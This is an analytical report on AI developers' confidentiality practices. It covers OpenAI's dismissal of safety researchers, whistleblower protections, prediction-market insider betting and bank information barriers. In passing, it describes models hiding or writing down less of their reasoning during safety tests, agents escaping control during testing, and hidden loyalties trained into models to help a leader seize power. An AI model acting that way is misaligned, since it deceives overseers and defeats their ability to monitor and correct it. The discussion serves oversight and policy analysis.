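| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

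OpenAI had good reason to investigate, because somebody had apparently talked to a reporter about one of its most closely guarded secrets. When employees discuss confidential work on an unapproved app and the messages disappear, neither the company nor an innocent employee can prove what the messages disclosed. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect the conversation if somebody steals a phone, but they also remove the record that a company needs to enforce a rule on how employees use information.

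OpenAI said it had reasons beyond the use of Signal for dismissing the three researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. On 9 October, the day after the researchers posted their letter, OpenAI's research leaders published a reply, which Financial Express printed in full. They described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said that the company forgives good-faith mistakes. They declined to give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

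Some public facts support OpenAI's statement that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and the company evidently did not dismiss them all. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

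The researchers' strongest argument is that OpenAI has never made an accusation specific enough for them to answer. All three say they received no written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason aloud, with "no details on what I said or did or when". Without a document, a date or a recipient, he can deny the charge only in general terms.

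OpenAI's explanation of Wang's dismissal is also hard to follow. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing the executive's inbox, but a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to how Wang used the access, but that would be a different accusation from the one she describes.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues write that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. An employee could have followed the practices in place in July in good faith and broken a rule that OpenAI considered clear by September.

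Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation, that Korbak used Signal with Greenblatt, or that Wang opened a sensitive email addressed to an executive. Neither has published evidence that any of the three passed on a secret, or that anyone at OpenAI chose to dismiss them because of their views. The approvals that Balesni describes and the further breach that OpenAI describes are supported only by each side's own account.

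According to thezvi, most outside commentators believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2023 memo about security, says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took his concerns to the board. This history justifies some suspicion, but we can't infer from it what happened in September 2026. thezvi acknowledges that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may have legal and ethical grounds for keeping them private.

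### The channel to outside evaluators

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. They asked the company to keep its promise of embedded evaluators, preserve monitorability, and say clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed about monitorability and remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

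On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked for answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

Outside evaluation continued after the dismissals, and OpenAI signed the November agreements with METR and three other assessors. But all three researchers objected that the terms let OpenAI hide whatever it wants. Balesni recalls seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why they were bargaining when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and thezvi quotes him saying that nobody had a good answer.

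Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff. Still, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe, so they may avoid some that OpenAI would have allowed.

### Why safety staff need wide access

Safety staff, like outside evaluators, often can't interpret a model's written reasoning without knowing how engineers built the model. Suppose a monitoring team finds half as many signs of deception in a new model as in the previous one, and concludes that the new model is more honest. An engineer with access to the design might know that the model just writes down less of its reasoning, but the firewall may keep him from seeing the monitoring results, so the mistake could go uncorrected.

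Korbak's own work required this kind of access. He helped investigate why monitorability dropped in Astra-class models, and such a drop may come from the training method or the architecture. Balesni's work also extended outside the company, because he was trying to get rival developers to agree not to build certain designs. They could agree to this only if someone was allowed to describe the designs to them.

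Safety staff's access also makes them a greater leak risk than most employees. OpenAI told CBS News that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust. A company that restricts their access after a suspected leak will reduce that risk, but it will also have fewer people who can recognise a dangerous result.

The House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees had enough access to see the problem, but they also needed to report it to someone who had the power to stop the tests and no launch date to meet.

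### When very few people know

Compartments can also shield company leaders who intend to misuse a model. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country. In the past, soldiers, officials and technical staff had to cooperate, and many attempts failed because enough of them refused. If AI systems could do that work, a leader would need fewer willing people.

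They identify three dangers. AI systems might be loyal to an institution's leaders rather than to its rules or the law. Somebody might train a hidden loyalty into a model, and that loyalty could persist as the model helps build its successors. A few people might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking, especially if a developer uses AI to speed up its own research.

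Tight secrecy makes the second and third dangers worse. If 500 employees know that a powerful model exists and can see roughly what it is doing, one of them may notice that the chief executive is using it to plan something unlawful. If only eight know, and the chief executive chose all eight, someone is much less likely to object. A hidden loyalty is also easier to train into a model if only one small team may inspect the training data.

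The argument depends on future systems that could replace much human cooperation, and no past case exists to test it against. It also does not support sharing the weights or the training method with the whole staff. Davidson and colleagues also want strong security, because a thief or a disloyal insider could take control of a powerful model too. A developer could reconcile these aims by limiting knowledge of the method to a small group while telling a larger group that the model exists, what it can do, who is using it and for what broad purpose. The people who can inspect the details should include some whom the chief executive did not choose and cannot dismiss.

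### What a confidentiality rule may not forbid

An employer may generally forbid staff to reveal its secrets to competitors, reporters or friends, but the law limits its power to stop them from reporting danger or wrongdoing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Legal protection has grown since then, but it depends on who the employee is, what they report and whom they tell.

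California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from adopting or enforcing any rule or contract that stops a "covered employee" from making certain reports, and from retaliating against her for making them. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs computing clusters and notices a danger may not qualify, and a contractor does not. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

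She may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. If she shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably all qualified as covered employees under SB 53. But the law does not list METR or Redwood among the recipients of protected disclosures, so it would not protect somebody who gave them confidential information without permission. It might protect the researchers for raising concerns with their managers, if those concerns involved a danger serious enough to meet the law's test. A court would then have to examine the evidence that OpenAI has kept private.

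The law limits catastrophic risk to particular events, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The event must also be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who found that a model was helping an executive gain political power, as instructed, might struggle to fit her report into that definition. California's older whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only when they report suspected violations of law.

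The Attorney General's office could use such reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes the allegations, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. An employee who knew which of those incidents mattered could tell officials what to ask for.

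Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. Neither rule gives much protection to someone who reports a dangerous model when no law has been broken.

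The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A worker can report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. She may go public if they fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. If she follows these rules and reasonably believes she has to reveal a secret to expose the breach, she is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The directive covers breaches of law rather than every safety concern, and it might not protect an employee in San Francisco.

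OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy lets employees report concerns to the company, including anonymously, or to government agencies, and prohibits retaliation. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to give staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither company gives staff a general right to show confidential material to an outside safety group.

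### A channel that protects secrets and reports

An employee who needs to report secret information needs someone who is allowed to hear it. A developer could give two or three people access to every compartment in advance, such as a lawyer who works for the board's safety committee and an outside assessor whom management can't dismiss. If the lawyer had to ask a project's leader for access after receiving a complaint about that project, the request would warn the leader.

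Suppose a researcher finds that a new model has hidden its reasoning during safety tests. She tells the lawyer what happened and where the test records are, leaving out the training method. The lawyer opens the records under his own authority, so she never has to copy files or send them through a private phone. He can ask the outside assessor whether the danger is real, and the two of them can take the matter to the board. The researcher can go to the Attorney General at any stage, and the company tells her this in writing.

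SB 53 already requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter. A director or officer accused of wrongdoing does not receive that report. A developer could open the process to all staff and contractors, since people outside the covered roles may also notice dangers.

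It is hard to keep a source anonymous in a small compartment. If only five people know a fact, a report that mentions it narrows the search to five. The lawyer could hide the source by regularly interviewing everyone in each compartment, whether or not anyone has complained. He could then open an inquiry after a round of interviews without revealing who prompted it.

Ordinary work with outside evaluators needs a separate written rule. It should name the people an employee may contact, the subjects they may discuss and the messaging tool they must use. The tool can keep a record that managers cannot read without a stated reason and approval from someone outside their department. With such a rule, Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal, and OpenAI could have checked what he told METR without asking for his phone.

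Before the company dismisses an employee over a suspected leak, it should tell her in writing which rule it believes she broke, when, and what information was involved. The notice can stay confidential. If she has also raised safety concerns, someone outside management should read the evidence and check whether the company treated others the same way for the same conduct. OpenAI could still ask an independent lawyer to do this for the three dismissals and publish only the conclusion.

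## Betting on model launches, and whether rules should cover all staff

OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers was about whom they had told and how. An employee can also misuse a secret by betting on it, without telling anyone. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, users trade shares in the outcome of a future event. A "yes" share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30 per cent chance.

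Mondaq's *Prediction Markets Permit Employees To Wager On Anything At Any Time* reports that people have bet on when a private company's chief executive will resign and when a tech company's new app will launch. It puts trading on prediction markets at about $28 billion in 2025. If shares in a launch by Friday cost 30 cents, an engineer who knows the model will come out on Thursday can more than triple her money within days, even if her employer isn't listed on a stock exchange.

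Such a bet can also leak the secret. If she buys enough shares to push the price to 70 cents, rivals and reporters who watch the market may guess that the launch is near. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* observes that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information because their bets make prices more informative. That benefits other users but works against a developer trying to keep a launch date secret.

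### The OpenAI dismissal and the suspicious wallets

In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee over bets on Polymarket and similar sites. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes an internal message from Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, telling staff that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information" in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI confirmed the dismissal but did not reveal the employee's name, the bets or the sums involved, so outsiders can't check the evidence.

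The same WIRED story cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, suggesting there may have been more such bets. Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger, which shows what each account, or wallet, has bet but not who owns it. Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions across 60 wallets on events connected with OpenAI. The events included the launches of GPT-5, the Sora video tool and the ChatGPT browser, as well as changes in Sam Altman's position as chief executive, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets* reports that 13 new wallets staked a total of $309,486 before the browser launch, an average of about $24,000 each.

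An insider who wanted to hide might well open a new wallet and make one large bet, but so might an outsider who had heard a good rumour. One trader could also own several of the wallets. Anyone who searches past bets for large, well-timed ones will also find some that were merely lucky. It would help to know how many new wallets bet as heavily on the wrong launch date and lost. No published evidence connects any of the 60 wallets to the dismissed employee or to anyone else at OpenAI. The analysis gives OpenAI a reason to investigate, but nobody can tell from it how many employees placed bets.

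### The charges against Michele Spagnuolo

The allegations in the Google case are much more detailed. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed a complaint against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes it as the first case of its kind against an employee of a public company. His alleged bets concerned Google's Year in Search, an annual list of popular searches, not AI models, but somebody could bet on a model's launch date in the same way.

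According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo looked up confidential data in an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" in red. He had certified that he understood several of Google's confidentiality and ethics policies. Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket* reports that he allegedly opened the rankings at least twice before placing related bets. Prosecutors say he risked about $2.75 million through a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon between 15 October and 4 December 2025, and made about $1.2 million when Google published the list.

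Lee (2026), in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info*, quotes some of the individual bets from the complaint. One was $613,587 that Pope Leo XIV would not be the most-searched person, at an average price of about 56 cents a share. That sum buys roughly 1.1 million shares, for a profit of about $480,000 if the bet wins. Another was $937,688 at about 85 cents that Bianca Censori would not come top. Someone watching for improbable wins might have ignored this bet because most of the market already expected it to succeed, but a person who knows the answer can also profit from a likely outcome if he stakes enough.

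People online had identified AlphaRaccoon as a probable tech company insider before the government began investigating. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* adds that, according to the CFTC's complaint, these suspicions informed the investigation. Polymarket says it worked closely with the authorities.

An FBI official spoke of Spagnuolo's "elevated access", but a Google spokesperson said he had used "a tool available to all employees", according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). The official may have meant only that Google's staff could see more than the public. If Google is right, a trading rule limited to the staff who prepared the list would not have covered him.

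Google placed Spagnuolo on leave, and the court set bail at $1 million. On 2 September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that his wagers were ordinary gambling, that the information had no commercial value to Google, and that the United States has no authority over an Italian living in Zurich who bet on a non-US platform. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes WIRED's observation that he does not outright deny profiting from internal information. A motion to dismiss usually argues that the charges would fail even if the alleged facts were true, so this is not an admission. The motion appears to be undecided, and no court has found that he did what prosecutors allege.

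### Which US laws can reach a bet

Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The money laundering charge depends on the other two because it concerns what he allegedly did with the proceeds.

**Commodities fraud** carries up to ten years in prison. The Commodity Exchange Act and Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, prohibit trading on important non-public information in breach of an existing duty. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove notes that the CFTC modelled the rule on the one US authorities use against insider trading in shares. The charge depends on the bet being a "swap", a type of financial contract. For an event contract to count as a swap, its payout must depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

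Courts have not settled which bets count as swaps. On 10 November Judge Colleen McMahon ruled at an early stage of a case that sports contracts on the platform Novig were not swaps, so New York could apply its gambling laws to them. The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) quotes a gaming lawyer who counts ten rulings on sports contracts by federal courts in the same circuit, all in favour of the states. A model launch has clearer commercial consequences than most sports matches, so prosecutors may find it easier to argue that a bet on a launch is a swap. This will probably be harder for a bet on who tops a list of searches.

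A ruling in Gannon Ken Van Dyke's case may help them with both kinds. Prosecutors accuse Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier, of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president with secret knowledge of the operation. On 26 October Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the charges he had challenged. The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that she left the swap question for trial but held that the commodities law covers people who trade on information entrusted to them. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 7 December.

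**Wire fraud** carries up to 20 years in prison and does not require a swap. Prosecutors must show that the defendant used electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by fraud, the property here being the confidential information. Judge Garnett held that the military's plans qualified as property because they were valuable to the military. She distinguished them from advance information about government payment rates for health care, which an earlier court had treated as regulatory, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). An AI developer could probably show that a launch date is valuable to it, because it keeps the date from competitors and plans its advertising around it.

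**Securities law** forbids an employee to trade shares or other securities on material non-public information, meaning undisclosed facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, if doing so breaches a duty of trust. A lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, suggests that launch news can be material. Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* reports an investor's claim that chief executive Sundar Pichai made the Gemini 3.5 Pro model seem on track despite disappointing training results. The suit concerns what Google told investors, not trades by its staff, and its claims remain unproven. But if a delay matters to investors, an engineer who learns of it should not sell her Alphabet shares before the news is public.

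### What employers forbid

A company can forbid bets that may be legal without waiting for the courts to rule on them. Apple did this in an insider trading policy that it filed with its annual report on 3 November 2026. The new clause prohibits staff from using Apple's confidential information on prediction markets, or passing it to others who might. TecnoAndroid's *Apple vieta ai dipendenti le scommesse sui mercati predittivi* points out that the clause applies whether or not the law would treat the bet as insider trading. The ban includes confidential information about Apple's suppliers, customers and other partners, even if it would not count as material under securities law.

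Apple's insider trading policy covers employees, officers, directors and contractors, and relatives who live with them or depend on them financially, according to iLounge's *Prediction Markets Covered by Insider Trading Policy of Apple*. Staff may still bet on prediction markets if they use no confidential information. The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, describes stricter rules at some banks.

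| Employer | What staff may not do | Must the company show misuse of inside information? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use confidential company information for personal gain, including on prediction markets | Yes |
| Apple | Bet with confidential information about Apple or its partners, or pass it to people who might bet | Yes |
| JPMorgan Chase | Trade on confidential information, including on prediction markets | Yes |
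| Bank of America | Trade certain contracts, including some about the company, the economy or financial services | No |
| Goldman Sachs | Bet on politics or financial markets | No |

Bans on betting on whole subjects are easier to enforce than bans on betting with inside information. If an Apple employee bets correctly on the colours of the next iPhone, she can say she guessed, and Apple would have to show what she knew. Goldman only has to show that an employee placed a forbidden bet. Mint's *Goldman Sachs bans bets on elections, markets* reports that Goldman can take away an employee's profits from such bets and dismiss repeat offenders.

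A ban by subject would suit an AI developer, which could forbid all staff to bet on any AI company's models, test scores, launches, share offerings or senior appointments. Including competitors matters because staff have friends at other companies and sometimes test the same products. An employee with no inside information would give up very little, since she could still bet on other subjects, such as football.

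### The case for covering everyone

Information about a launch spreads well beyond the people whose jobs require it. Colleagues mention dates at lunch, and a studio booking or the start of outside evaluations can reveal when a launch is coming. Mondaq's article calls the group of employees with access to information people can bet on "vast". A list of executives and project leaders would leave out many of them.

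Kalshi found that a video editor at the YouTube star MrBeast's company had bet about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, with nearly perfect results. Kalshi said that he probably had access to inside information, fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years. Fortune (2026) reports that the company then dismissed him. An editor has a fairly ordinary job and might not appear on a list of senior insiders, but he sees the video before the public does.

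Lists also go out of date. An employee might join a project and its chat channel three weeks before the compliance team hears about it. A rule for all staff covers her during those weeks. It is also easier to remember, because she doesn't have to check whether she is on a list or whether a particular fact counts as material.

It also makes it harder for employees to claim they did not know. Prosecutors expect Van Dyke to argue that military personnel did not widely regard such bets as illegal or improper, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*. The judge has not yet decided how much evidence of other soldiers' bets Van Dyke may use. An AI company can prevent much of this argument by having every new employee read and sign a one-sentence rule.

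### The case for designated roles

Signing a policy may not be enough. Van Dyke had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Spagnuolo had certified that he understood Google's policies. If the allegations against them are true, both broke the rules anyway. A company that wants to catch violations has to check on its staff, which costs far more than a ban.

A compliance team could ask 80 people to declare their brokerage accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, request permission before they trade, and explain anything unusual. With 4,000 people, the team would spend most of its time on trades by employees who have no inside information worth trading on. The company would also have to protect a great deal of private financial information about them, and any of them could still hide a wallet.

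A short list also makes responsibility clearer. The launch manager knows she is on it, has had specific training and knows whom to ask before she sells shares. When one general rule covers thousands of employees, each may assume it is meant for somebody more senior. The case for lists is therefore strong when a rule requires paperwork or supervision, but much weaker for a simple prohibition that places almost no burden on an honest employee.

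### How much the number of people matters

An illustrative calculation shows that a company gains from limiting who has access to launch plans, but gains little from limiting who the ban covers. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.001 chance of misusing the plans in a year, independently of everyone else. The chance that none of *n* people misuses them is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

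| Situation | Chance of at least one misuse in a year | Expected number of people who misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 people have access, with no rule | 98% | 4 |
| 4,000 have access, and a rule stops only the 80 on a list | 98% | 3.9 |
| 4,000 have access, and a rule for all halves each person's chance | 86% | 2 |
| Only 80 have access, with no rule | 8% | 0.08 |

The second row is the most relevant to whom a trading rule should cover. Even if the rule worked perfectly on the 80 people it covered, the other 3,920 could still bet, and the chance of misuse would barely change. Covering everyone reduces that chance more, but keeping the plans from people who don't need them reduces it most. These results support limiting access to a small group while applying the betting ban to all staff.

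The 0.001 figure is made up, and nobody has the data to replace it. If the true chance were ten times lower, the chance of at least one misuse among 4,000 people would fall from 98 per cent to about 33 per cent. We can't estimate the rate from the known cases, because they include only people who were caught or came under suspicion, and companies may not announce every dismissal.

The 80 people closest to a launch know the date earliest and with the most certainty, so their information is worth more on a betting market. If each had a 1 per cent chance of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse among them would be about 55 per cent rather than 8 per cent. This supports supervising them more closely, though they may also be more careful because they have more to lose.

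People also don't decide independently. An employee who sees a colleague make money from a bet may copy them, and friends may share tips. In an extreme case, the 4,000 employees might form 400 teams of ten, in which either everyone bets or nobody does. The expected number of people who misuse the plans would still be four, but because the misuse would be concentrated in a few teams, the chance of any misuse in a year would drop to 33 per cent, and the company would have ten people to investigate when it happened.

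Finally, the calculation weights every misuse equally, so the MrBeast editor's $4,000 of trades count the same as the $2.75 million that Spagnuolo allegedly risked. It also assumes that people either have access or don't, which leaves out employees who have inferred the date.

### How public companies combine the two

Public companies usually forbid everyone to trade on material non-public information and add stricter rules for people likely to have it. They often bar directors, senior executives and finance staff from trading during blackout periods, such as the weeks before quarterly results. At other times, these people may still need pre-clearance, which is the legal department's permission for each trade. Under these stricter rules, the company doesn't have to prove that anyone used a secret, because the trade itself is a violation. Apple's policy already had blackout periods and general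 bans on trading on inside information and tipping off others before it added the clause on prediction markets.

An AI developer could use the same structure for launches. The ban on AI-related bets would cover all staff and contractors. People who can open the launch plan, the final test results or the draft announcement would also be subject to a blackout on trading shares in the developer, if it is listed, and in any listed partner whose share price the launch might move. They would declare their accounts and ask permission before trading those shares outside the blackout.

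The developer should build the list from its access records rather than from job titles. When a manager gives an engineer access to the launch folder, the system can immediately add her to the list and send her the rules. She should stay on it until the company publishes the information, even if she moves to another project first, because she still knows the launch date. Someone must also add people who heard the plans in a meeting, since access records don't cover meetings. In a bank, a control room maintains such lists.

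A blackout can itself reveal information. If the company suddenly tells 60 people that they can't trade, they and anyone they mention it to will suspect that a launch is close. The company can reduce this risk by starting the restriction when someone joins the project, months before anyone sets a launch date, or by holding regular blackouts whether or not a launch is planned.

Mondaq's article suggests that employers also watch prediction markets for bets on their own information. A developer could do this without collecting any data on its staff. If the price of a bet on the correct launch date jumped two days after a meeting, the company would have reason to check who attended and to ask the platform to investigate. It should not treat attendance as proof, because a trader might have learned the date another way.

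## Information barriers in securities firms

For decades, banks and brokers have kept insider lists and reviewed their staff's trades as part of the barriers between their advisers and traders. US regulators have inspected these barriers since at least 1990. Economists have also tested them against trading records, which nobody has been able to do for an AI developer.

### Why one firm may advise a company and trade its shares

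Suppose a manufacturer, Alder, secretly plans to buy a listed rival, Birch, and hires a large bank to advise it. Birch's share price will probably jump when Alder announces its offer. The bank's advisers know this, and its traders buy and sell Birch shares every day. If the traders happen to buy Birch shares shortly before the announcement, the bank will appear to have traded on its client's secret.

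The bank could stop trading Birch, but a large bank advises so many companies that doing this every time would mean giving up much of its trading business, and each sudden halt would tip off the market. *Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2025) describes the alternative that US law allows. Under Rule 10b5-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, a firm has a defence if the person who decided on the trade didn't know the secret and the firm had reasonable procedures to keep such secrets out of trading decisions. The barrier protects Alder and lets the bank keep both businesses, which gives the bank a commercial reason to maintain it.

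Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act makes the barrier a legal duty. It requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to "establish, maintain and enforce" written policies against the misuse of material non-public information (MNPI). The policies must be reasonably designed for the firm's business. Congress created the duty in 1988, after several insider trading scandals.

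A firm can break this law by failing to enforce its policy, even if the policy is well written. The SEC can also penalise a firm for inadequate policies when nobody has traded illegally. The brokerage Janney Montgomery Scott paid $850,000 to settle such a case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to CCBJ, the SEC said that Janney had failed to enforce some of its own rules, including one that only compliance staff could chaperone meetings between investment bankers and research analysts.

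Congress left the choice of controls largely to the firms. SEC staff reviewed those controls in 1990 and found that "no two systems are alike", with firms ranging from tight central control to little or no review. SIFMA's *Protecting Firm and Client Information MNPI and Client Confidentiality* (2020) lists some common features of the programmes, including staff training, trading limits and reviews, physical barriers, and a formal procedure for letting people across the information barrier.

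### Following one deal through the system

In September 2012, SEC staff published a report on information barriers at 19 brokerage firms. SEC examiners had visited six of the largest, and two industry regulators, FINRA and the New York Stock Exchange, had visited the rest. *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers* (Rocklen and Catalano, 2012) summarises the findings in enough detail to show how Alder's deal would pass through such a firm and where the process could fail.

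Firms divide their departments into a private side, whose staff routinely receive secrets, and a public side, whose staff handle trading, sales and published research. Alder's advisers are on the private side. They typically work in a separate area and are not allowed to trade Birch shares.

The adviser who takes Alder's first call must promptly report it to the control room, the compliance unit that records who holds which secrets. Until he does, nobody is checking trades in Birch. Some of the 19 firms had no safeguard against a late or missing notice. Others reviewed earlier trades whenever a notice arrived, and some gave compliance staff direct access to the bankers' deal system, so they relied less on bankers remembering to report.

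**Listing.** If the control room decides the information is material, it adds Birch to a list. A watch list is normally confidential to compliance staff, who let trading continue and check it for signs of misuse. A restricted list goes to a wider group of employees and forbids or limits trading in the companies on it. SEC staff also described hybrids of the two.

A restricted list prevents trades that a watch list can only detect. But if the control room puts Birch on the restricted list in the first week, every trader who reads the list will suspect a deal, just as a sudden trading blackout at an AI developer would suggest a launch. A bank can avoid this by using the watch list first and the restricted list once the deal is public.

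Examiners found that some firms waited for a formal mandate from the client before adding a company to their list, although they had been receiving confidential information since the first conversation. Others removed a company when the deal became public, even though their bankers were still working on it and might be the first to learn that it was about to collapse. Some firms also kept no record of why they had judged a transaction immaterial, so nobody could check whether the judgement was reasonable.

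Alder may need to sell new shares to pay for Birch, and its advisers want to know how investors would react. An experienced saleswoman on the public side could tell them, but they would first have to tell her about the confidential deal. Compliance staff call this a wall-crossing. According to CertFuel's *Information Barriers and Watch / Restricted Lists*, a study guide for securities exams, she signs an acknowledgement and the firm records the crossing, names the deal, and flags her account so that she cannot trade freely during the deal or for some time afterwards.

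When a firm deliberately gives a trader non-public information about a company, the crossing record lists the trader's name, the company and when access began. This should make the trader's later trades easy to check, yet some firms did no focused review of trading after such crossings.

**Surveillance.** Compliance staff compare trades with the lists and look for unusual patterns. They might question a purchase of Birch by an account that is newly opened, has never traded Birch before, or has put much of its money into it. An account that trades several companies on the watch list is more suspicious, because its owner may have a source inside the bank. Firms had also begun to check other products tied to a company's fortunes, such as credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay its debts.

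The examiners wanted a brief written reason whenever a reviewer cleared a suspicious trade, not just a note that someone had "reviewed" it. Some firms reversed any personal trade an employee made without permission, even if the firm would have approved it. The examiners also liked this rule, which leaves employees nothing to gain by trading before they ask.

Even a complete record of trades may not show whether a secret leaked. *Financial Conglomerates and Information* describes how JP Morgan's bankers advised Verizon on its secret plan to buy a company called RCC. JP Morgan owned no RCC shares when Verizon hired it, but its traders began buying them while the bankers were still working on the deal. RCC's price rose 34 per cent when Verizon announced the purchase. The trades look the same whether a banker tipped off the traders or the traders were skilful or lucky.

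### Managers above the barrier

Some managers need confidential information from both sides of the wall. For example, the person who decides whether the bank should lend Alder a few billion dollars may also supervise the traders. Many firms classify such managers as "above the wall".

The examiners found that at some firms these managers received secrets without any record, monitoring or restriction. Many of them were responsible for sales and trading. A manager in this position can misuse a secret without repeating it. If he knows about Alder's plan, he might ask the trading desk why it owns so little Birch.

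The brokerage Sidoti had a conflict of this kind involving its founder and chief executive, who managed a hedge fund the firm set up in 2014. Sidoti kept a daily restricted list of shares that its employees, including the chief executive, could not trade personally. According to Day, the fund traded shares on that list 126 times between November 2014 and May 2015. The firm could see from the list which trades were risky, but nobody stopped the fund from making them.

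According to *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024), an economics paper on these barriers, firms now typically record each time a manager who oversees both sides receives a secret, and the manager must then stay out of any related business. This is easier for a deputy than for a chief executive, because a firm can usually find another deputy to make the decision.

### How secrets got round the procedures

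Informal conversation was the hardest weakness to fix. The SEC (2012) reported a "significant amount" of undocumented contact between people who had secrets and people who might profit from them. Firms considered some of these contacts too many to record, so they relied on general prohibitions and asked employees to report their own slips. This worried the examiners, but they recommended no solution, as Rocklen and Catalano point out. OpenAI's tents have a similar weakness.

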